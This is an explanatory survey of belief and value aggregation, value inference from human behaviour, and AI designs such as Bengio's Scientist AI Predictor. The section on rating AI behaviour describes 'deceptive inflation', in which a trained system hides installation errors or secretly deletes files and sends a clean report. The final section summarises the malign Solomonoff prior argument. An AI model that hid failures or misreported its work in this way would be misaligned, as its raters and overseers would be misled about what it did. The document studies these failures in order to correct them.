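Mongin's *The Paradox of the Bayesian Experts* includes a theorem about two people. Suppose their probabilities differ, and their utilities are neither the same nor exactly opposite once we allow for scale. An observer who wants to rank acts by expected utility, and to prefer one act to another whenever both people do, must copy one person's probabilities and utilities. If the observer must also side with one person whenever the other is indifferent, no ranking meets all these conditions.

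The proof is short. By the same reasoning as in Harsanyi's theorem, the observer's score for any act must be a weighted sum of the two people's expected utilities. Take an act that leads to outcome R in state s and otherwise to something that everyone scores at 0. Then

P₀(s)U₀(R) = a₁P₁(s)U₁(R) + a₂P₂(s)U₂(R)

where P₀ and U₀ belong to the observer. An act that leads to R in every state gives U₀(R) = a₁U₁(R) + a₂U₂(R). Substituting this into the first equation, we get

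a₁[P₀(s) − P₁(s)]U₁(R) + a₂[P₀(s) − P₂(s)]U₂(R) = 0

This must hold for every R, including one that matters to the first person but is worth 0 to the second. So either a₁ is 0 or the observer has the first person's probabilities. Similarly, either a₂ is 0 or the observer has the second person's. Since the two people disagree, one of the weights must be 0.

With three or more people, the theorem needs further assumptions about how much their beliefs and utilities differ. Without those assumptions, the observer can sometimes find a compromise. *When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?* (2025) shows that the impossibility also holds for much more general kinds of preference than expected utility.

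### A duel that both men want

The theorem leaves a choice between giving up expected utility for the group and giving up the Pareto condition. Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler (2004), in *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes*, use a duel to argue against the Pareto condition. Two gentlemen may fight at dawn, and the loser will die. Each values winning at 1, no duel at 0 and losing at −5. If a gentleman thinks his chance of winning is p, the duel is worth

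p × 1 + (1 − p) × (−5) = 6p − 5

to him, so he wants to fight only if he puts his chance above 5/6, or about 83%. Suppose each puts it at 85%. The duel is then worth 0.1 to each of them. Both want to fight, and the Pareto condition implies that society should want them to.

But their beliefs cannot both be right, because only one of them can win and the chances they give themselves add up to 170%. No single belief could make both of them want to fight, because it would have to put the first man's chance of winning both above 83% and below 17%. If society gives their utilities equal weight, the duel scores 1 − 5 = −4 whoever wins, so it is worse than no duel on any shared belief.

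Mongin (2015), in *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, gives a less violent example. Everyone in a small, traditional country wants a bridge to its fast-growing neighbour. Some want the traditional way of life to end and expect the bridge to end it, while the others love that way of life and expect the bridge to bring only a little convenience. Mongin calls such agreement "spurious unanimity" and argues that it gives an outside organisation no reason to pay for the bridge. The bridge might still be a good idea, but someone would have to study its likely effects to find out.

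Gilboa and colleagues therefore apply the Pareto condition only when everyone agrees on the probability of every outcome. They prove that the group's utility is then a weighted sum of its members' utilities, and its probability function is a weighted sum of theirs. The two sets of weights can differ, so a hospital could give a surgeon's beliefs about an operation more weight than a patient's without giving the surgeon's wishes more weight.

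Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2013), in *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance*, defend a related condition on the grounds that beliefs, unlike tastes, can be wrong. Their condition requires society to respect a unanimous preference only if some shared belief could justify it for everyone. A trade between someone who likes apples and someone who likes pears meets this requirement, but the duel does not.

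### Trouble with averaging beliefs

Averaging people's probabilities can throw away evidence. In an example from Mongin, two people each draw a ball from an urn, look at it in private and put it back. Suppose a tenth of the balls are white, and we want to know whether the number of white balls drawn is even. Someone who has drawn a white ball thinks this is 10% likely, because it is true only if the other person also drew one. If both people say 10%, the average is 10%. But each would say 10% only after drawing a white ball, so both drew white and the number is certainly even.

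*Bayesian social aggregation* (2024) similarly objects that the 2004 theorem's Pareto condition can commit society to a preference that everyone would abandon after pooling their private information. A planner who knows enough about people's beliefs to apply the condition already knows enough to pool that information for them. In the urn example, if the two people told each other their probabilities, each would realise that the other had drawn a white ball. Averaging is easier to defend for disagreements that remain after such a conversation.

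The result also depends on whether we average people's probabilities before or after new evidence arrives. Suppose one person thinks a claim is 90% likely and another thinks it 10% likely, and both see evidence that is nine times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. Their average was 50%, and updating that gives 90%. If they update separately, they reach about 99% and 50%, which average only 74%. To get 90%, we have to raise the first person's weight from 50% to 82%, because she gave the evidence a higher probability.

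### A cake whose colour matters

In *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, Critch (2017) found that an efficient agreement between people with different priors shifts their weights in this way, but the weights apply to what they want as well as what they believe. The paper considers two people choosing a policy for a machine they will share. A policy is *Pareto optimal* if no alternative is better for one person without being worse for the other, with each judging by their own beliefs.

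In Critch's example, Alice and Bob have a robot that will divide a cake. Each values a whole cake at 30, half at 20 and none at 0. Alice is 90% sure that the cake will look red to the robot, and Bob is 90% sure that it will look green. Neither cares about the colour. If the robot always cuts the cake in half, each gets a value of 20. If it gives Alice the whole cake when it looks red and Bob the whole cake when it looks green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27, so both prefer the second policy.

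No fixed weights can produce that policy. Suppose the robot looks at the cake and then maximises r times Alice's utility plus (1 − r) times Bob's. It gives Bob everything if r is below 1/3, gives Alice everything if r is above 2/3, and cuts the cake in half if r is in between. Only when r is exactly 1/3 or 2/3 do two options tie, so that the robot could use the colour to choose between them, and even then either Alice or Bob can expect a utility of no more than 20.

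Critch proves that a Pareto-optimal machine must instead choose the action with the highest value of

w₁ × P₁(observations) × E₁ + w₂ × P₂(observations) × E₂

Here w₁ and w₂ are the starting weights, P₁(observations) is the probability that Alice's beliefs gave to what the robot has seen, and E₁ is what she would now expect the action to be worth to her. P₂ and E₂ are the same for Bob. If the starting weights are equal, we can leave them out, and the robot scores its options for a red cake as follows.

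| Action | Alice's part | Bob's part | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All to Alice | 0.9 × 30 = 27 | 0 | 27 |
| Half each | 0.9 × 20 = 18 | 0.1 × 20 = 2 | 20 |
| All to Bob | 0 | 0.1 × 30 = 3 | 3 |

The rule follows from Alice and Bob judging policies in advance. A Pareto-optimal policy maximises some weighted sum of their expected utilities. Each person's expected utility is a sum over everything the robot might see, with each case multiplied by the probability that person gives it. Since the robot can respond to each case separately, it can maximise each case's part of the sum separately, with Alice's and Bob's probabilities for that case multiplying their original weights. If they have the same beliefs, the probabilities are equal and drop out, which leaves Harsanyi's sum with fixed weights.

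In effect, the robot settles a bet between Alice and Bob, but only if they disagree enough to make the bet worthwhile. If Alice were 60% sure of red and Bob 60% sure of green, the bet would be worth only 18 to each of them, so the robot would cut the cake in half.

The shift can be extreme. If Alice's beliefs give each of ten successive observations twice the probability that Bob's do, her weight relative to his grows 1,024-fold. Bob accepted this risk because he expected to be the better predictor, but he may not want to keep the agreement once he has lost. Critch and Russell (2017), in *Servant of Many Masters*, acknowledge that such contracts help only if people uphold them after the bets are settled.

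Critch also describes the machine as if it were unsure whether Alice has both the correct beliefs about the world and the right utilities to pursue, or Bob does. Evidence for Alice's view of the facts then counts as evidence for her values, even if she and Bob each keep facts and values strictly apart. Critch calls this interpretation a bit unnatural, but speculates that something similar might explain why people sometimes feel that observing the world has answered a moral question.

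A machine that serves Alice and ignores Bob is also Pareto optimal, so the theorem does not determine what a fair agreement would be. The theorem assumes that Alice and Bob know each other's beliefs and still disagree. Critch warns that people might misreport their beliefs to gain influence over the machine.

### Combining the parts or the whole

Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler combine beliefs with beliefs and values with values. Critch keeps each person's beliefs and values together and adds up the resulting expectations. With equal weights, the two methods give different results for both the duel and the cake.

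| | Duel | No duel | Bet on the colour | Half each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each person's own expectation | 0.1 | 0 | 27 | 20 |
| Pairs combined whole | 0.2 | 0 | 54 | 40 |
| Beliefs and values combined separately | −4 | 0 | 30 | 40 |

Combining beliefs and values separately prevents the duel, but it also overrules Alice and Bob, who would both rather bet. Keeping each person's beliefs and values together allows both the bet and the duel. Critch's case for this second method is mainly practical. Two countries that cannot agree on a policy for a shared AI may each build their own and race to finish first, so a shared system has to appeal to each country given its own beliefs and values. This is a good reason to offer them bets if either can walk away, but it does not show that the bets are good for them, and the duel suggests that some are not.

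The separate method also requires an observer to know each person's beliefs and values, which the theorems about bets and rewards show is difficult. Working from preferences requires the observer to know much less, which Mongin counts as an advantage. Combining pairs whole needs only the products of probability and utility, which stay the same however we divide them into the two. But an observer who knows only the products cannot tell a spurious agreement from a genuine one. This affects systems that learn from many people's feedback. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) describes a method that fits several reward models at once, so that together they match how often people chose each answer. This preserves disagreement between raters, but their choices alone do not show whether they disagree about facts or about values.

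A group formed by combining each person's beliefs and values as a unit may have no definite beliefs. Suppose the better shot is certain to win the duel, and each gentleman is 85% sure that he is the better shot. The combined score for the first man's victory is 0.85 × 1 + 0.15 × (−5) = 0.1 if he is the better shot, and 0.15 × 1 + 0.85 × (−5) = −4.1 if he is not. The group's utility therefore depends on the state, although neither man's does. Mongin shows that such a group satisfies every version of the Pareto condition, but that its preferences do not determine its probabilities.

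Like value learning, the separate method needs outcomes whose value doesn't depend on anyone's beliefs. Jeffrey's theory has no such outcomes, so Broome concludes that the method can't be used within it. Broome also proves, under strong assumptions, that a group's ranking of news can satisfy both Jeffrey's axioms and the Pareto condition only if the group's members agree about probabilities.

Demski has suggested, without a worked-out proof, that combining people in Jeffrey's theory by adding their vector-valued measures (the arrows that go P units across and P × V units up) would give Critch's result. This works for the cake if Alice and Bob think the robot is equally likely to take each action whatever the colour. Adding their arrows for a red cake then gives the three actions values of 27, 20 and 3, as in Critch's formula.

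Adding people's arrows can reverse a preference they all share if they give the options different probabilities. Suppose two partners in a firm are waiting to hear which supplier has won a contract. The first values news of A at 10 and news of B at 9, and thinks A has a 10% chance and B 80%. The second values A at 1 and B at 0, and thinks A has an 80% chance and B 10%. Both would rather hear that A has won. But adding their arrows gives A a value of (0.1 × 10 + 0.8 × 1)/0.9 = 2 and B a value of (0.8 × 9 + 0.1 × 0)/0.9 = 8, so the firm would rather hear that B has won.

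## Experiments on people: inferring values when beliefs are unknown or mistaken

Every day, people watch someone act and guess both what she believes and what she values, although the theorems make it look almost impossible to learn both this way. If a man opens a door, looks inside, closes it and turns round, most onlookers will guess that he wanted something and thought it was in the room. In *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing*, Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues (2017) measured how people make such guesses and tried to reproduce them with a computer model.

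### The student and the food trucks

In one experiment, people watched animations of a hungry student looking for lunch. A Korean, a Lebanese and a Mexican food truck sometimes visit his campus, which has only two parking spots. As he leaves his office, he can see the Korean truck in the nearer spot, but a building hides the other spot. He walks past the Korean truck and round the building, sees the Lebanese truck there, and goes back to the Korean one. On average, viewers judged that he liked Mexican food best, Korean next and Lebanese least, even though the Mexican truck never appears in the animation. They also judged that he had expected to find it behind the building.

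In the model, the student is a fairly rational planner who notices whatever is in his line of sight, updates his beliefs by Bayes' rule, and weighs how much he would enjoy each truck's food against a small penalty for every step. He usually takes the best action but sometimes slips. The model starts with a wide range of possible beliefs and desires, all about equally plausible. For each combination, it calculates how likely the student would be to take the path he took, then uses Bayes' rule to find the probability of that combination given the path.

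A simplified version of the calculation shows how much his path reveals. Suppose the detour costs him 2 units of effort whatever he finds, and only the Mexican truck could make it worthwhile. He will go and look only if

P(Mexican truck is there) × (worth of Mexican − worth of Korean) > 2

He might prefer Mexican food by a margin of 10 and think the chance is above 20%, or prefer it by a margin of 2.5 and think the chance is above 80%. When he turns back from the Lebanese truck, we also learn that he prefers Korean to Lebanese. His path shows the order of his preferences, but we can't separate how strongly he likes Mexican food from how confident he is, just as we couldn't separate the architect's prize from her chance of winning it. The model averages over all the combinations that fit his path, so its estimates of strength partly depend on the range it started with.

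Sixteen people rated the student's desires and initial beliefs in 73 scenarios. In a second experiment, 176 people knew which food carts someone preferred, saw only the path he took while looking for one, and had to infer where each cart was. Baker and colleagues compared the average ratings with the full model, with two versions that each lacked one of its assumptions, and with a set of rules of thumb about movement, such as "he wants what he walks towards". The table shows the correlations, where 1 would be a perfect match.

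| Model | Desires | Beliefs | Locations of hidden carts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.91 | 0.78 | 0.91 |
| He always knows where the trucks are | 0.72 | −0.02 | 0.63 |
| Walking costs him nothing | 0.75 | 0.10 | 0.46 |
| Rules of thumb about movement | 0.62 | 0.77 | 0.61 |

A model that leaves out false beliefs also gets desires wrong. If the student had already known that the Lebanese truck was behind the building, he would have had no reason to walk past food he liked better than Lebanese. The effort of walking matters because a detour that took no effort would be very weak evidence of what he hoped to find.

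The rules of thumb matched people's ratings of belief about as well as the full model did, but Baker and colleagues had to fit ten weights to people's answers, and a new set of 48 for the second experiment. The full model needed only one fitted number, for how often the student slips. Still, the full model's success with desires and hidden carts is stronger evidence for it than its success with beliefs.

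These experiments measure whether the model agrees with people, and people might be wrong. The student is a triangle on a screen, so there is no fact about what he believed. The researchers also left out five scenarios that did not fit the assumption that he was rational, and they suggest that people's assumptions about each other may be accurate for simple tasks like walking to lunch, but people may overestimate each other's rationality elsewhere.

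Lunch is also an easy case because a Mexican lunch is presumably as good behind the building as in front of it, whereas money might be worth less to Mr Smith if his wife died. Even here, the method sometimes fails. If the student finds the far spot empty and goes back to the Korean truck, neither people nor the model can infer whether he was hoping for Mexican or Lebanese food.

The food-truck experiments identify some of the shared assumptions that Armstrong and Mindermann think people rely on, and specify them precisely enough to program. An AI that used these assumptions would probably interpret behaviour much as a human onlooker does, including when the onlooker is mistaken.

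### Asking people what they expect

Economists can also ask people what they believe. Charles Manski has long argued that economists should collect people's probability estimates instead of assuming that everyone's expectations are accurate. Surveys now do this routinely. The US Health and Retirement Study, for example, asks people for the percent chance that they will live to 75.

From one such answer, the observer could tell whether the architect enters her competition because she thinks she has a 10% chance of a prize worth 100 to her or a 50% chance of one worth 20. He doesn't need to know her real chance, so he can recover her values even if she is badly mistaken about it.

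But the observer has to trust the architect's answer. People often say "50%" when they mean that they have no idea. If the architect does this but decides as if her chance were 10%, the observer will estimate the prize's value to her at a fifth of what it really is.

Another method is to ask people to make predictions and then check their accuracy. In *Inferring Hidden Motives*, Stanley, Zhang and Lewis (2025) used a simple game in which one player chooses between two ways of paying herself and another person. Suppose she chooses 3 points each over 4 for herself and 1 for him. She may care about his score, or she may just dislike being ahead. The researchers varied the payments widely to separate such motives. Some participants also switched between making their own choices and predicting another player's. Their choices gave evidence about their own values, and their predictions gave evidence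 about what they thought other people valued.

Most people put some weight on a stranger's payment, but about nine times as much on their own. They disliked being ahead of the other player more than being behind. Yet when they predicted other people's choices, they initially expected others to dislike being behind more. An observer who had only these predictions could have learned what people believed about each other's preferences, but would have been wrong about their own.

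Even these predictions do not measure belief alone. Someone's predictions may look erratic because she thinks the other player is erratic or because she is careless herself. Stanley and colleagues used a single number to cover both explanations because the games were too short to tell them apart.

### What a tennis serve reveals

The study of tennis servers that Rawat and Rust cite does the reverse, assuming that the servers want to win the game and inferring their beliefs. In *Disequilibrium Play in Tennis*, Anderson, Rosen and colleagues (2024) analysed where leading professionals aimed their serves, which can go to the receiver's left or right, or at his body.

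Good servers vary the direction to stay unpredictable. In theory, if both players play as well as they can against each other, every direction should give the server the same chance of winning, because otherwise he would use the better one more often. Anderson and colleagues found that for most of the top players they studied, the chances differ. They calculated that Rafael Nadal could have raised his chance of winning a service game against Novak Djokovic from 71% to 91.5% by choosing directions better, as long as Djokovic did not adapt. A small advantage on each point adds up over a game, so a server who wins 55% of points instead of 50% wins about 62% of games.

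The best players in the world might give this up because they plan badly, or because they are wrong about how well each kind of serve works. To find out why, the researchers worked out what a server would have to believe for his choices to make sense, under three assumptions about how far ahead he thinks.

The beliefs inferred from Nadal's serves depend heavily on the assumption about how far ahead he plans. He won about 79% of his service games against Roger Federer. If he plans the whole game in advance, his serves make sense only if his beliefs imply that he will win about 64% of those games, which is much too pessimistic. If he thinks only about winning the current point, the beliefs that explain the same serves imply that he will win about 81% of the games, which is close to the truth.

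The model in which players think one point at a time fitted best for four of the ten main pairings, the one-serve-at-a-time model for three, and the whole-game planning model for one. A purely statistical description fitted the other two best. Anderson and colleagues conclude that the players' main problem is mistaken beliefs about their own and their opponents' strengths, because a player who thought one point at a time with accurate beliefs would do almost as well as a perfect planner.

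That conclusion is plausible, but an observer needs much more than a known reward to reach it. A player who only tries to win the current point could be short-sighted or could simply care about each point, and his serves would look the same either way. Tennis is also an unusually favourable case, because thousands of recorded serves show how often each kind works, and hardly anyone doubts that professionals want to win. An assistant helping someone choose a career would have no comparable records and would be less sure what the person wants.

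### When people believe what they want to

All these methods become harder to use if a person's beliefs depend on her values. Many people suspect this, because gamblers and investors often seem too hopeful. But Maya Bar-Hillel and David Budescu pointed out in 1995 that early experiments on this question had shown only wishful betting, in which people may bet more boldly on an outcome they would like without thinking it any likelier.

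In *Wishful Thinking*, Mayraz (2011) therefore asked 145 Oxford students to look at charts of past wheat prices and predict the price at a later date. Half were "farmers", who would sell wheat at that price, and half were "bakers", who would buy it. They received £1 for every £1,000 of profit, up to £12, and a bonus for accuracy. Everyone saw the same charts and was randomly assigned a role, so any consistent difference between the two groups' forecasts should come from what the students stood to gain.

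Farmers' forecasts were £452 higher on average, on a scale from £4,000 to £16,000. The gap is less than 4% of the range, but it is too large to put down to chance. The gap was £635 for the charts that students found hardest to predict and £269 for the others. Students who were more confident in their forecasts also showed a larger bias, which counts against the idea that they thought the task was hopeless and just named a price they liked.

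Because accurate forecasts earned a bonus, a cautious farmer might predict a low price so that she would get the bonus when her wheat sold badly and she needed the money most. This would make wishful thinking look smaller than it is. Mayraz left out 13 students who admitted to shading their forecasts. With them included, the gap was £390.

Larger bonuses did not reduce the bias.

| Maximum bonus for accuracy | Gap between farmers and bakers |
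|---|---|
| £1 | £298 |
| £2 | £560 |
| £5 | £645 |

The increase may be due to chance, but the figures rule out one well-known theory. Markus Brunnermeier and Jonathan Parker proposed that people balance the pleasure of looking forward to good news against the losses from being wrong. If so, the bias in this experiment should have been a fifth as large with a £5 bonus as with a £1 bonus. Mayraz infers that wishful thinking can affect decisions however much is at stake, but a £5 bonus is too small to support such a general claim.

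Mayraz's own theory is that a person's beliefs are distorted according to the formula

P_wishful(state) ∝ P(state) × e^(k × payoff in that state)

where P(state) is what she would believe if she had nothing to gain, and k measures her optimism. Suppose the evidence makes a high and a low price equally likely, the better price is worth 1 unit more to each person, and k is 0.5. The farmer will think a high price 62% likely, and the baker will think it 38% likely.

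The Jeffrey–Bolker transformation can also raise the probability of good outcomes, but it adjusts the values to match, so the person's preferences stay the same. A wishful farmer doesn't adjust her values this way, so her optimism changes what she does. Suppose her wheat will sell for either £16,000 or £4,000, and someone offers her £11,000 for it now. On the evidence, the two prices are equally likely, so waiting is worth £10,000 on average and she should accept unless she enjoys risk. But she thinks the high price is 62% likely, so she expects £11,440 from waiting and refuses.

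An observer who assumes that she believes what the evidence supports will conclude that she likes to gamble. If an AI then combines this supposed taste for gambling with the accurate probability of 50%, it may also refuse the offer, repeating her mistake while believing that it has corrected for it. To infer her values, the observer needs to know the belief she acted on, whether or not it was wishful. Measuring her beliefs when she has no stake would give a more accurate estimate about wheat, but using that estimate would lead the observer to misjudge her values.

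None of this suggests that belief and value are the same thing. Mayraz could detect wishful thinking only by treating them as separate, giving people the same evidence but different stakes and then measuring their beliefs.

It is less clear how general the effect is. In *Farmers and Bakers*, Huseynov, Taylor and Martinez (2022) repeated the experiment online with 181 people and found the reverse. Bakers' forecasts were $427 higher than farmers', and the forecasts of people with no role fell in between. Only farmers who were more willing to take risks forecast high prices. Hedging could produce this pattern, because cautious farmers would lower their forecasts and less cautious ones would not. But hedging would make sense only if participants' pay depended on the price of wheat. Huseynov and colleagues report paying $8 for taking part and $10 for a forecast within $50 of the right answer,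 but mention no payment for profits. If the profits were imaginary, the farmers had little reason to hope for high prices, and the experiment was a weak test of Mayraz's result.

They also asked cattle producers, as buyers or sellers, to guess the market price of bulls from videos. The producers did show an optimistic bias, which disappeared when the researchers added standard measures of each bull's breeding value. This fits Mayraz's finding that the bias is larger when the evidence is less clear.

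*Anticipatory Anxiety and Wishful Thinking* (Engelmann, Lebreton and colleagues, 2024) reports five experiments in which 1,714 participants had to identify patterns, some of which could lead to an electric shock or a loss of money. Participants were less likely to identify these threatening patterns correctly than the others. The effect was stronger when the patterns were harder to make out. Paying people more for accuracy helped only when extra effort could make the pattern clearer.

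When participants could gain money from the patterns instead, Engelmann and colleagues found no wishful thinking. This is hard to reconcile with Mayraz's result, because the Oxford students could only gain. Together, the experiments give better evidence that people underestimate the chance of things they dread than that they overestimate the chance of things they hope for. If so, an AI should be most careful about assuming that people's beliefs are accurate when they face illness, loss or danger, which is also when they are likely to need its help.

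### Rating what seems to have happened

People who train AI systems by rating them can be mistaken about the world, like the rater who wrongly thought a drug was safe, or about what the system did. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, describe an early experiment in which people watched videos of a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball. Sometimes the hand was only in front of the ball, but the raters thought it was holding the ball and gave it a good rating. They also cite work by Wen and colleagues in which language models led people with limited time or expertise to overrate the models' answers and programs.

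Suppose a system installs software, and a rater values a working installation at 10 and a broken one at 0. She sees only the screen. The system can show error messages, or it can use a less reliable method that hides them. If it hides them, the screen always looks clean, and she thinks there is a 90% chance that the installation worked.

| | Installations that work | Average rating | Average true worth |
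|---|---|---|---|
| Errors visible | 80% | 8 | 8 |
| Errors hidden | 60% | 0.9 × 10 = 9 | 6 |

Training on her ratings will favour hiding the errors, because it treats a rating of what she believes happened as a rating of what did happen. She has not lied or changed her values, and each rating is reasonable given what she can see.

Lang et al. (2024) analysed this problem by modelling the rater's belief as a probability distribution over everything the system might have done, given what she saw. Ordinary RLHF then favours whatever scores best on average under that belief. This can produce *deceptive inflation*, in which the system makes its results look better than they are, as in the table. It can also produce *overjustification*, in which the system sacrifices real value to make its good work visible, for instance by using a slower method because it prints a reassuring log.

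A designer who knows what the rater believes can correct for it, as supporters of value learning intend. Her ratings of visible results show that success is worth 10 to her and failure 0. If the designer also knows that a clean screen makes her 90% confident of success, he can tell that her rating of 9 reflects that confidence, not the worth of the result. He can then apply her values to the real success rates, which gives 8 for showing errors and 6 for hiding them.

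Lang and Forré point out that nobody forms a probability for every possible sequence of events. They propose describing a rater's beliefs by *features*, which are general properties such as "the task is done" or "files were deleted". The rater has a fixed value for each feature, and her rating is

Σ (how far she believes the feature is present) × (its value to her)

The true worth of what the system did is the same sum with the features that were really present.

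Suppose she reads one report, believes that the system did the task and deleted nothing, and rates the system 10. She reads another, believes that it did the task and deleted some files, and rates it 4. Doing the task is therefore worth 10 to her, and deleting the files is worth −6. If the system later does the task, secretly deletes files and sends her a report like the first, she will rate it 10. The designer can correct the score to 10 − 6 = 4.

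He could not do this if every report had led her to believe that nothing was deleted, because her ratings would be the same whether a deletion was worth −6 or −600 to her. Lang and Forré prove that this ambiguity disappears if every combination of features that could occur can be built by adding, subtracting and rescaling combinations she has believed occurred. She does not need to have seen every case. For example, the two reports above are enough to work out the value of deleting files without doing the task, which she never rated.

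The proof assumes that the designer knows which features the rater cares about, which of them were present, and what the rater will believe after seeing any given report. It also assumes that the rater can give an exact numerical score. Lang and Forré accept that designers don't even have a list of the features people use. They show that a different set of features will work if the designer can convert it into the rater's features by rescaling and adding, and if the same conversion correctly represents the rater's beliefs. They suggest looking for such features inside large AI models, because other researchers have used simple calculations of this kind to turn a language model's internal activity into concepts that people recognise.

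The paper proposes this but reports no experiment. The model would have to represent what a rater thinks happened separately from what did happen, and a designer would need some way to check that it had done so. Deception may be a particularly difficult case. A rater may object to a hidden deletion much more than to an open one, but if a report hides the deletion successfully, she will not suspect it. To learn how much she minds, someone has to show her examples in which she finds out.

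### Asking again after the consequences

A designer can avoid estimating some of the rater's beliefs by collecting ratings after the rater has seen the outcome. Suppose one answer recommends a strong drug that brings relief worth 10, but has a 20% chance of a serious side effect that makes the whole outcome worth −50. Another recommends a safe, milder drug that brings relief worth 6. A rater who thinks both drugs are safe scores the answers at 10 and 6. If she rates them after seeing what happened, the strong drug will average 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (−50) = −2, and the milder one will still get 6. The designer learns that the milder drug is better for the rater without having to find out what she believed about side effects.

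In 2025, Kaiqu Liang and colleagues tested a version of this called *reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation*. Waiting for real consequences would take too long, so they showed evaluators simulated ones before asking for feedback. They used this feedback to train AI advisers for shopping, restaurants and online courses, and found that these advisers served users better than advisers trained with ordinary RLHF.

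The simulation depends on its own assumptions about what is likely. If it leaves out the side effect, the rater will still approve of the strong drug. The method replaces her forecast with the simulator's, which is an improvement only where the simulator draws on information she lacks or shows her something she had overlooked.

The form of the feedback matters as well. In RLHF, raters usually pick the better of two answers without saying how much better it is. If each rater sees one outcome, four out of five will see the strong drug work and prefer the answer that recommended it. A reward model trained on those picks will score the dangerous answer higher, even though every rater now knows what happened in her own case. To avoid this, the designer would have to collect numerical ratings, or show each rater the whole range of outcomes and how often each occurs.

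## Evidence from AI systems: designs and tests of language models

An AI's designers can decide where to put its beliefs and its values, whereas an observer has to take people as they are. Researchers can also ask a language model the same question thousands of times in fresh conversations, or retrain it and ask again, which they couldn't do with a person.

### A predictor with no goals of its own

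The simplest way to keep belief and value apart is to build a *world model*, which predicts the results of each action, and a separate objective, which scores those results. A delivery robot's world model might predict how long each route takes and how often parcels break on it, while its objective sets how many minutes of delay are as bad as one broken parcel. Engineers update the model if a road closes and change the objective if customers become less patient.

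An AI system designed with separate components for beliefs and goals may still mix the two after training. MuZero, a game-playing program from DeepMind, learns a model that predicts only what its planner uses, such as future rewards and good moves. Its engineers could not simply give it a new goal, because the model may omit information that was irrelevant to the old one.

Scientist AI, a project led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, is meant to keep goals out of the learned part of the system altogether. His Montreal nonprofit, LawZero, bases the design on the principle that understanding can be separated from any preference about how the world turns out. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposed a system that generates theories to explain its data and uses them to answer questions. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson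 and colleagues (2026) argue formally that the system's central part, the Predictor, would be safe. The Predictor receives a statement and some context, and returns the probability that the statement is true.

Ordinary language models learn by imitating human text, and Bengio and colleagues think the models pick up human drives as a result. Their design therefore labels the training data, so that "The Earth is flat" becomes a record that a certain society said so in a certain year. The statement that the Earth is flat becomes a separate hypothesis, and the Predictor has to give it a probability when explaining why the society made the claim. Even if many people repeat the claim, the best explanation may be that they share a false belief. The design also stores value judgements such as "Torture is wrong" as things people said, so the Predictor can learn what people value without the designers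 having to decide whether moral claims can be true.

The second safeguard is that training pushes the Predictor towards the probabilities that follow from its prior and a fixed set of data. No training signal may favour a Predictor because of what happens when people use its answers. RLHF, by contrast, rewards answers for their effect on a rater.

The values are in ordinary code around the Predictor. Before releasing an answer, the code uses the Predictor to estimate how much the answer would raise the probability of a specified harm, and withholds it if the increase is too large. The designers choose the harm and the limit, and Bengio and colleagues describe the overall limit on risk as a normative choice. In a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, Bengio explained how to turn the Predictor into an agent. The code would use it to estimate how likely each action is to achieve the user's goal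 and a safety goal, then choose an action based on those estimates. The user could change the goal without changing the system's beliefs. Bengio also warned that a clever search for good actions may find the ones the Predictor is wrong about. His remedy is for the system to estimate how reliable each of its answers is and reject questions it cannot answer reliably.

When a forecast affects the outcome it predicts, more than one forecast can be accurate. Suppose a bank is sound as long as its customers stay calm. If the system announces a 5% chance of failure, they stay calm and the chance is 5%. If it announces 90%, they withdraw their money and the chance is 90%. Bengio and colleagues require a published forecast to remain correct after people react to it, and both forecasts meet that requirement. In their design, the surrounding code chooses between the forecasts and can pick the safer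 one. Accuracy alone cannot determine which forecast to announce, so the designers also have to rely on a value.

The safety argument itself is about imperfect Predictors. A dangerous one would make exactly the errors that let a harmful plan past the checks. Bengio and colleagues prove that

P(training produces a dangerous Predictor) ≤ C × R

Here R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any group of untrained Predictors about equally far from the target, and C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. They give the example of a Predictor that checks a mental-health chatbot's replies. Suppose that serious harm requires it to misjudge 100 replies to each of 100 users, and that 1% of Predictors make any given misjudgement. If the errors were independent, the chance that a Predictor would make all 10,000 would be 0.01^10,000, or 10^−20,000.

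However, errors in a trained network are unlikely to be independent, and one mistaken idea about what harms people could cause thousands of errors. The theorem does not assume independence, but it does not give values for C or R. Bengio and colleagues accept that nobody can compute these values directly in practice, but they expect C to be small because training does not reward causing harm.

When LawZero released the paper in July 2026, the design was a specification, not a working system. Bengio and colleagues state what the labelling step must achieve but give no finished algorithm for it, and they leave tests of their main assumptions to future work. Wiblin, who conducted the interview, reports that critics doubt the approach would be so solid in practice and worry that it will arrive too late to matter. *Some Thoughts on Bengio’s Scientist AI* objects that a system cannot work out what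 causes what from observation alone, without making causal assumptions or acting. A commenter replied that some good assumptions are easy to find, such as that causes come before effects. The training data would also include results from experiments people have already run.

### The trouble with a neutral prior

The Predictor's answers depend on its prior as well as its data. Bengio and colleagues want the prior to be "broad and epistemically neutral", and suggest one that favours theories with short descriptions. But the length of a description depends on the language it is written in, as it does for Armstrong and Mindermann's planners.

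Suppose two theories about a new solvent fit all the data equally well, but only the second implies that heating the solvent will release a poisonous gas. If each extra bit of description halves a theory's prior probability, and the second theory is 10 bits longer, its odds are 1 to 1,024, or about 0.1%. In a language with a shorter term for the reaction, the second theory might be only 4 bits longer, which would make its odds 1 to 16, or about 6%. A system that blocks any action with more than a 1% chance of releasing poison would allow heating under the first prior and forbid it under the second. The choice of prior therefore determines what the system permits, even though neither prior contains a preference. More data would help only if the two theories made different predictions about it, and the system's safety check matters most for actions nobody has tried.

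A stranger objection concerns the Solomonoff prior, which considers every possible computer program as an explanation of the data and gives shorter programs more weight. *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (Xu, 2020) sets out an argument by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano. Some short programs simulate universes, and intelligent beings could evolve in one of them. If these beings realised that someone was using the prior to make decisions, they might arrange for their universe's output to match the data so far and then give a false prediction when it would benefit them. Wyeth (2025), in *Changing my mind about Christiano’s malign prior argument*, gives the argument some credence, partly because the prior does not account for the predictor being a computer inside the world it predicts, but he still has many reservations about whether the argument works.

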